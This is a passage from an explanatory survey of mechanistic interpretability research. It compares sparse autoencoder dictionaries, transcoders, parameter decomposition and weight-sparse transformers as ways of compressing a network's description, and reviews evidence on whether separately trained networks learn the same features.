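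The method is more useful for choosing between dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained several on images of handwritten digits, with about the same error. The widest and sparsest dictionaries learned whole digits, much like the training images, while the narrowest learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which are useful features because many digits share them.

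### Feature splitting and composite entries

As dictionaries grow, one entry often splits into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three entries, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters. Splitting shortens each token's list of entries but lengthens the dictionary.

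Ayonrinde and colleagues show when it is worth adding dictionary entries so that fewer are active at once. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of tokens. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option always has fewer active entries on average, so sparsity alone would favour it. But if A and B are independent, stating which entries are active takes 0.95 bits per token with three entries and 0.94 with two, so splitting makes the description slightly longer. If A and B occur together in 8% of tokens, three entries take 0.69 bits and two still take 0.94, so splitting makes it shorter.

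Leask and colleagues tested what larger dictionaries add by inserting their entries into smaller ones. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries. Some inserted entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the layer's activations, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others repeated what it already contained, and made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced similar existing entries.

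They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first, and found that many entries were combinations of simpler features. An entry for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, six entries are enough to describe every combination of three colours and three shapes. A large dictionary may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one entry has to be active for each coloured shape. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the two dictionaries would need 200 and 10,000 entries respectively.

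This partly supports compression, because a large dictionary can itself be shortened by describing its entries in terms of simpler ones. But it undermines the idea that dictionaries reveal a single correct list of a network's parts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. A study by He and colleagues also found a practical drawback to large dictionaries. For attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, a dictionary of 65,000 entries preserved the model's performance less reliably than one of 16,000 with the same number of entries active at a time. They suggest splitting as a possible cause.

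Single-meaning entries may also be an inefficient code. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) proved in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that requiring purer entries can never make the best achievable code more efficient, and can force a dictionary to use more active entries or accept a larger error. The loss of efficiency is greatest when concepts often occur together, because a merged entry can then cover several of them at once. Their estimates of its size depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that concepts are perpendicular. Still, the result gives reason to doubt Gauderis and colleagues' conjecture that descriptions become easier to understand as they become shorter. Mencattini and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver already share the dictionary, so they do not count the information needed to describe it.

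### Structure in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the part of the activations that a dictionary misses is far from random noise. A description that leaves it out may therefore lose some understanding of the network. They tried to predict this error from the original activations with a linear formula, for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and often about half of the error vector itself. Larger dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

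The predictable half may consist largely of features that the dictionary has yet to learn. It can't be added back to the code, because the formula that predicts it needs the original activations, which the receiver doesn't have. The unpredictable half stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active entries held fixed. Sparse autoencoders trained on this half alone reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable entries. This half also raised the model's prediction error in proportion to its size.

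Engels and colleagues reduced the reconstruction error somewhat by using the dictionaries of earlier layers. Extrapolating from the dictionaries they tested, they expect the rest to persist in larger ones. Gao and colleagues likewise fit their results best by assuming that some error remains however large the dictionary becomes. A complete description has to include that remaining error at every token.

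### Random networks and random dictionaries

A more basic worry is that a sparse autoencoder might find neat entries in any network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the randomized networks. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled entry, then used it to judge which tokens activated the entry. The scores for these judgments were often similar for random and trained networks, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance when the network received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

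Almost all random sets of weights have no short description. If a dictionary looks as good on a random network as on a trained one, its apparent quality can't be evidence that the trained network is compressible. The structure probably comes from the text, since words are sparse to begin with and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores do not reflect. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should. In random networks, most entries at every depth responded to one or a few particular tokens. An addition entry that works in both tables and citations would be hard to explain as a property of single tokens, so the random-network test weakens the evidence from average scores much more than the evidence from the best individual examples.

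Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one version they fixed the entries at random directions, in another they let each entry move only slightly from its random start, and in a third they fixed the encoder. These restricted dictionaries came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
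| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting specific concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Four types of sparse autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features, and the rare features it misses are the ones most like Lillicrap and Kording's tail of special cases.

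### Entries that copy neurons

Some transcoder entries correspond to single neurons in the model's weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and looked for entries whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these entries made up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. They were active often enough to supply 58% to 83% of all activity. They were much rarer in early layers.

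The other entries varied more between training runs, stayed closer to their random starting values, and did not match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Many still represented recognisable concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a set of two-word phrases and, for 76% of them, found an entry that responded most strongly to the phrase itself. Almost no neurons did this. But much of what these entries add may describe the text more than the layer's computation.

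They then kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained one small correction to the output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it copied the layer's output less accurately. For late layers, the network's own neurons may therefore be nearly as good a dictionary as a learned one, without requiring extra bits. Using neurons saves space but makes the dictionary somewhat harder to interpret, because neurons still have several meanings when they are only weakly active. It also doesn't shrink the original weights, which already include every neuron.

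### One input and the whole list

The list of dictionary entries active on one token is short. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders it has roughly a hundred entries, and specifying 100 entries out of 30 million takes about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, not counting their values. Explaining a whole prompt takes much more. The links between active entries can run into the millions, and after Ameisen and colleagues removed the least important entries and links, hundreds of entries and tens of thousands of links often remained. This pruning typically cut the number of entries tenfold and reduced the behaviour explained by a fifth. The explanation also takes the model's attention patterns as given and needs a separate correction for the transcoder's errors on each prompt.

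No full dictionary of known size is short, and most are at least as large as the weights they are meant to explain. They also leave part of the network's activations unexplained. Dictionaries support the claim that a network reuses features, and they compress records of its activations, but they have not yet produced a shorter description of a network. The composite entries suggest one way to shorten a dictionary. A more direct approach is to look for reusable pieces in the weights themselves.

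## Splitting the weights into reusable pieces

Dictionaries of activations don't explain the weights that do the computing, and transcoders replace those weights with a substitute that has far more units. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a substitute can perform computations that the original layer can't, so matching outputs don't show that the two work the same way. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights themselves into simple pieces that add up to the original network. The sum of any selection of pieces is a possible setting of the same network's weights, so the method can't rely on units that the network lacks.

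### Rank-one pieces

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, in which every entry is a number from one list, U, multiplied by a number from another list, V. For example, U = (1, 2) and V = (3, 0, 1) give a matrix with the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). For an input x, the piece computes

(V · x) U

It measures how much of the direction V the input contains and writes that amount of the direction U to the output. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but stating a rank-one matrix of that size takes only 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers. A full weight matrix W is a sum of pieces plus a remainder Δ:

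W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ, summed over all pieces c

A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented the first version of the method in 2025. Its components could each extend over all of a network's weights. The method looked for components of low rank (the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it), using low rank as a stand-in for a short description of the components active on each input. It was tested on three toy models with known mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, called this version impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. Their replacement used rank-one components and tested them by removing random amounts of those that seemed unnecessary. The 2026 method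 adds an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the most damaging removals.

### How training finds the pieces

For each token, a separate network assigns every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that removing any part of the piece should leave the output unchanged, and an importance of 1 means that the whole piece has to stay. To test these values, the training procedure multiplies each piece by a strength

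m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0.4 can therefore fall to 40% of its strength but no lower. The network then runs with the altered matrix

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ

plus a variable share of Δ, which always has importance 0. If D measures how far two sets of predictions differ, the faithfulness loss for an input x is

D(f(x | W), f(x | W′))

Training lowers this loss both for random values of r and for values the adversary chooses to maximize it. The adversary rules out the lookup table of invented pieces described earlier. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, a search could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random.

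Two further losses keep the account of each token short and the pieces simple. For a batch of N tokens, let s_c be the sum of gᵖ for piece c over all the tokens. The losses are

minimality = (1/N) Σ s_c

simplicity = (1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings s_c closer to a count of the tokens that need the piece. A final term penalises the squared size of Δ, so the pieces add up to nearly the original weights.

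Minimality alone would allow one piece to do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece has importance 1 on 500 tokens, 250 for each job. Splitting it into one piece per job leaves Σ s_c at 500, but lowers the sum in the simplicity loss from 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484, to 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,986. The logarithm can also be justified by counting the bits needed to store each piece. An error in a piece does harm every time the network uses it, so the most frequently used pieces need the most precise numbers, which take more bits.

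### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on The Pile, a large text dataset. They split 24 matrices containing about 28 million weights in total. They did not split the table of vectors for the model's 50,277 tokens, which holds the other 39 million. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, for each token.

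| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into its training the original network reached the same loss. With only the 205 pieces that have importance above 0, predictions for each token are about as accurate as the original network's were after 12% of its training. The comparable figure for GPT-4's 16-million-entry dictionary was about 10%, but that dictionary replaced only one layer, whereas these pieces replace every layer. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and may not have used their training compute equally well.

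The accounts of different tokens combine reliably only if the pieces marked as unneeded really are unneeded. The adversary's removals raised the divergence from the original predictions to 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero, so removing only pieces marked as unneeded can severely damage the network's predictions. They expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust, and they don't know whether the present one is robust enough for combining accounts of single tokens into an account of the whole network.

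### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders for the same model and used each method to replace all four layers of neurons at once. For a given number of active parts, the pieces raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. But the pieces were trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to copy each layer's output.

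The pieces lost their advantage when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. One set of transcoders, trained with each reading the original model's activations, raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the pieces. But transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each had to read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every arrangement. This suggests that the pieces follow the layers' own computations more closely, even though a transcoder can be more accurate under the conditions it was trained for.

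The number of pieces in use also seems to depend more on the network than on the researchers' settings. When the researchers allowed anywhere from half to four times the original number of pieces, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, the number of transcoder entries in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

The set of pieces found is less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and compared each piece with its closest match in another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score 0.01. The U and V directions, compared separately, scored about 0.5, while the directions in ordinary transcoders scored 0.81. The same network may therefore have many equally good decompositions. This makes it harder to regard the pieces as the network's true parts,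 but it doesn't prevent compression, which needs only one short catalogue of pieces.

### Counting the numbers in the pieces

A piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers. The matrices in the layers of neurons measure 768 × 3,072, so their pieces each contain 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Depending on how many pieces are of each kind, the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, compared with 28.3 million weights.

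The counts for each layer narrow this range because no layer could have more than 3,072 attention pieces. For the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues also give the number of pieces in each attention matrix, which is enough to calculate the total.

| Layer | Pieces in use | Needed per token | Numbers in the pieces | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 45 | 7.2–14.2 million | 7.1 million |
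| Second | 848 | 19 | 2.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Third | 1,943 | 50 | 3.0–7.5 million | 7.1 million |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92 | 6.3–13.3 million | 7.1 million |
| All four | 9,972 | 205 | 18.8–37.4 million | 28.3 million |

The full list of pieces could contain a third fewer numbers than the list of weights, or a third more. The first layer's pieces contain at least as many numbers as its weights, while the second layer's contain a third as many. The second layer's query matrix has 15 pieces, whose 23,040 numbers would replace 589,824 weights. Its value matrix has 226 pieces and would shrink by about 40%. The savings come from matrices doing less than their size allows, not from many copies of a template within a matrix.

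Even this count may make the pieces look like better compression than they are. The loss of 2.72 is for all 38,912 pieces, which contain 121 million numbers. The idle pieces may still supply part of the weights, so a description that drops them could be less accurate. An exact description also needs Δ, which has as many entries as the original matrices. If some rise in loss is acceptable, the plain list of weights can be shortened too.

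A reader who already has the catalogue needs only about 1,400 bits to specify which 205 of the 9,972 pieces matter for a single token. But the dimensions of the network that assigns the importances imply about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. A reader can run all the pieces together without this network, but would need another way to find the pieces that matter for a new token.

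Bushnaq and colleagues also use description length to group pieces that tend to work together. In their formula, they treat the length of the catalogue as negligible, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for dictionaries, but the catalogue makes up almost the entire length of a description of the weights.

*Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the company that led the work, concludes that evidence is mounting against the view that parameters are "irreducibly, impenetrably complex". The pieces support this if it means that the weights contain structure people can interpret. In a test that asks a language model to spot the odd one out among texts, pieces with importance above 0.1 were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder entries. The pieces don't yet show that the network as a whole has a shorter description.

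### Pieces shared between attention heads

Most pieces of the attention matrices extend over several heads, so reusing them shortens the description somewhat. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads attend to the previous token and other recent ones. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece changed it very little. The layer has six heads, each with 128 rows of the query matrix. Describing the query piece separately for every head would take 6 × (768 + 128) = 5,376 numbers, because each description would repeat the 768 numbers of the direction V, whereas the shared piece stores V once and takes 1,536.

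Both pieces matter on more than 96% of tokens, so the method can find parts that are almost always in use. But in a discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token.

A circuit can easily look simpler than it is. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest pieces that could make this prediction with everything else removed, and found 14. But those 14 failed completely when the adversary could restore some of the other pieces. Including the adversary in the search produced a much larger circuit. Even for the simpler case of predicting ">" right after "u", the circuit had 162 pieces.

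### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer that matters on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They kept its V, which recognises the emoticon, and replaced its U with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely:

U Vᵀ → −α u Vᵀ

Here u is the direction for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because V · x is negative on emoticons. Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

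They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the edit did but disturbed other text more. They had also picked an easy case, in which a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon study, found that further training of the same model worked better when it went through the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

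Such edits are a modest step towards meeting Lillicrap and Kording's test. A person rewrote half of one piece and could predict the result, but the other 9,971 pieces and the emoticon detector came from training.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the approach more or less ready for larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, are more cautious, although Sharkey worked on both projects. They say that scaling up takes vast amounts of computation, and propose decomposing only what a model uses for a chosen task, with a single complex component handling everything else. This reduces the computation needed but may leave most of the network undivided.

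### Networks trained to have few weights

Another way to get simple weights is to train a network in which most weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

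They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, most of which play no part in the task.

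A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. This circuit is harder to isolate. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and supporting components that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217.

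The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think this kind of sparsity is unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense models. For a fixed total size, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model larger improves both circuit size and capability, but in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

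These networks are compressible by design. When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording its position takes about 11 bits and its value perhaps 16, for a total of 27 bits instead of the 16,000 needed to list all thousand weights. A fairer comparison is with a dense network that performs equally well, which may be much smaller. The saving is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, because the training procedure imposed it. Ordinary networks are under no comparable pressure to use few connections, and may produce the same outputs in a more tangled way.

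There is some evidence that sparse and dense networks work alike. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. These experiments suggest that some signals correspond, but they don't show that the dense weights form an equally small circuit.

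### Doubts about the small circuits

Small circuits can be misleading even within a sparse model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. It then applied the same pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since training would not have taught the model the nonsense task, the pruning must have created the behaviour through its choice of which nodes to remove.

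Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time in sentences about two people of the same gender. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman, and many of the resulting circuits failed on the same-gender sentences. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The bracket circuit is better supported than most, because it predicted errors that the unpruned model then made.

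Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks and examined single weights. They removed a weight, found the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L_removed − L)

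where L is the original loss, L_removed the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss with the weight partly restored. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule could cover no more than half of the text and had to keep working on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
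| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity makes single weights easier to understand. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models. The rules don't compress the weights either. A 60-character rule takes 480 bits, 30 times the size of a 16-bit weight, and describes only when the weight matters, not its value.

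A more direct test for ordinary networks is to make their existing weights sparse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for circuits in dense models by rewriting a weight matrix as the product of two matrices of mostly zeros. According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, doing this to one matrix in GPT-2 small raised the loss by 0.0009 when half the entries were zero and by 0.008 when three quarters were. The original matrix has about 2.4 million weights. With three quarters of their entries at zero, the two new matrices together have fewer nonzero entries than the original has weights only if the layer of units between them is narrower than about 2,460. A full description must also record where the zeros are.

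## Whether separately trained networks learn the same parts

A dictionary or a set of weight pieces describes one network. According to the universality hypothesis, a second network trained starting from different random weights would have much the same parts. Since Olah and colleagues proposed this, researchers have tested it on neurons, attention heads, dictionary entries and small networks that do arithmetic. Their results range from about 1% agreement to nearly complete agreement, mostly because the studies compare different things.

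### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that all models trained in similar ways form the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that the models follow common principles but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary parts.

If strong universality holds, much of a description of one network also applies to the next. If only weak universality holds, a catalogue can include the common principle once, but it also has to list how each network implements it, and that list could be short or long.

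*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four ways two networks can be alike: in their outputs, the steps of their algorithms, the information in their activations, and the functions of their individual components. Two networks might both sort lists correctly but use different methods, or use the same method without any matching neurons.

### Neurons in five GPT-2 models

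Gurnee and colleagues tested the strictest kind of agreement, between single neurons. Their setup favoured agreement, because the five models they compared had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

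With thousands of candidates, some neurons correlate well by chance. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and calculated

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture)

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary.

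The few universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Some responded to words that begin with a particular letter, some to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that removing them significantly increased the loss.

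These figures are strong evidence against universality at the level of neurons, but weaker evidence against it at the level of features. Because of superposition, two networks can represent the same feature but spread it across their neurons differently.

### Dictionary entries matched across models

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare features without relying on neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used them to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba models have no attention heads and instead carry information forward in a state that they update at every token. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 entries for each layer of both models, then looked for each Pythia entry's best Mamba match across a million tokens.

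| Pythia entries compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Two dictionaries for the same model don't match perfectly, so some of the mismatch between models comes from the dictionaries. Changing the architecture lowered the average match by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The models' neurons, by contrast, showed almost no sign of matching.

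The best matches were mostly simple entries that fire on individual tokens, while more complex ones typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found single-token entries even in random networks, so some of the agreement may come from the text both models processed rather than from anything they learned.

Wang and colleagues also found an induction circuit in Mamba with much the same structure as the one in transformers. Mamba, though, often uses a short convolution to record information about a token in its state only at the next position. The two models therefore use the same algorithm for induction but implement it with different components.

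*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests whether matching entries are also arranged in similar ways. It pairs entries by their activations, then compares the geometry of the two sets, ignoring any overall rotation. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, one measure of similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, based on the distances between entries, was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero.

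Before scoring, they discarded pairs that responded to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common, and cases where several entries had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The high score therefore shows that two models can have a similar core of features, but it doesn't measure the similarity of the other 80%.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each. It explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. But each model still needs its own encoder and decoder, so sharing a dictionary reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of weights.

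### Dictionaries that disagree about one network

Dictionaries are unreliable for comparing networks if two dictionaries trained on the same network contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the dictionary's random seed. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same entry in the other dictionary (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries were still easy to interpret, so a single dictionary misses features that another would contain.

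In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 and found much more agreement. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found almost no agreement.

| Study | Model | Entries with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
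| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Several, including Gemma 3 and Llama | 1.1–3.9% |

All three studies used a threshold of 0.7 but matched entries by different rules. The lowest figures count only pairs in which each entry is the other's nearest neighbour. That rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found that one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results as taking the nearest entry. The studies also used different models and trained their dictionaries differently. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises with longer training and falls as dictionaries grow.

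Entries that don't recur across runs seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable entries, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%. The unstable entries were active less than half as often and responded more to punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Different runs also placed their unstable entries in roughly the same region of the activation space, so the dictionaries may cover the same region but divide it along different axes.

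Paulo and Belrose concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge as they grow. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed set of features, starting with the most common. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries. The two conclusions are compatible if dictionaries consistently recover the common features and differ mostly in the rare ones. Agreement would then be weakest for the rare special cases that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind.

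Searches for circuits can disagree in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits in the same model using different samples of data, but the connections that most of the circuits shared accounted for over 99% of the performance the researchers wanted to explain. Two networks with different published circuits may therefore be more alike than those circuits are.

### Attention heads and rotated features

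Attention patterns refer to positions in the text, so researchers can compare them directly, without a dictionary. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times from different seeds. For each head, they searched the same layer of another model for the head with the most similar attention on a set of prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth.

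Heads in the early and late layers also resemble one another within a single model, so good matches between models are easier to find there. The middle layers have the most distinctive heads and the least agreement between models. Unlike the unstable dictionary entries, the unstable heads in the deeper layers tended to matter more to the model than the stable heads in the same layers.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that networks trained from two seeds learn the same features in rotated coordinates, so their activations match after the rotation is undone, even though their raw weights look unrelated. If the rotation were the only difference, the second network would take little space to describe given the first. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 adjustable numbers, about 0.2% of the 124 million weights in GPT-2 small. But rotating the residual stream and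 adjusting the weights to fit leaves every head's attention pattern unchanged, so the mismatched heads that Bali and colleagues found must differ in some other way.

Comparisons of whole layers have led to a similar dispute. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, networks converge on a common model of reality as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the same inputs were still close neighbours in different networks.

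In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction can remove a real trend, so convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. They treat the measures as tests of varying strictness, and two models can pass one test but fail a stricter one. Calling two networks "the same" therefore means little without specifying which test they passed.

### Group operations

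Researchers can compare small networks more thoroughly because they can work out nearly everything these networks do. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

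Mathematicians can represent such operations as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix for undoing c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c = ab.

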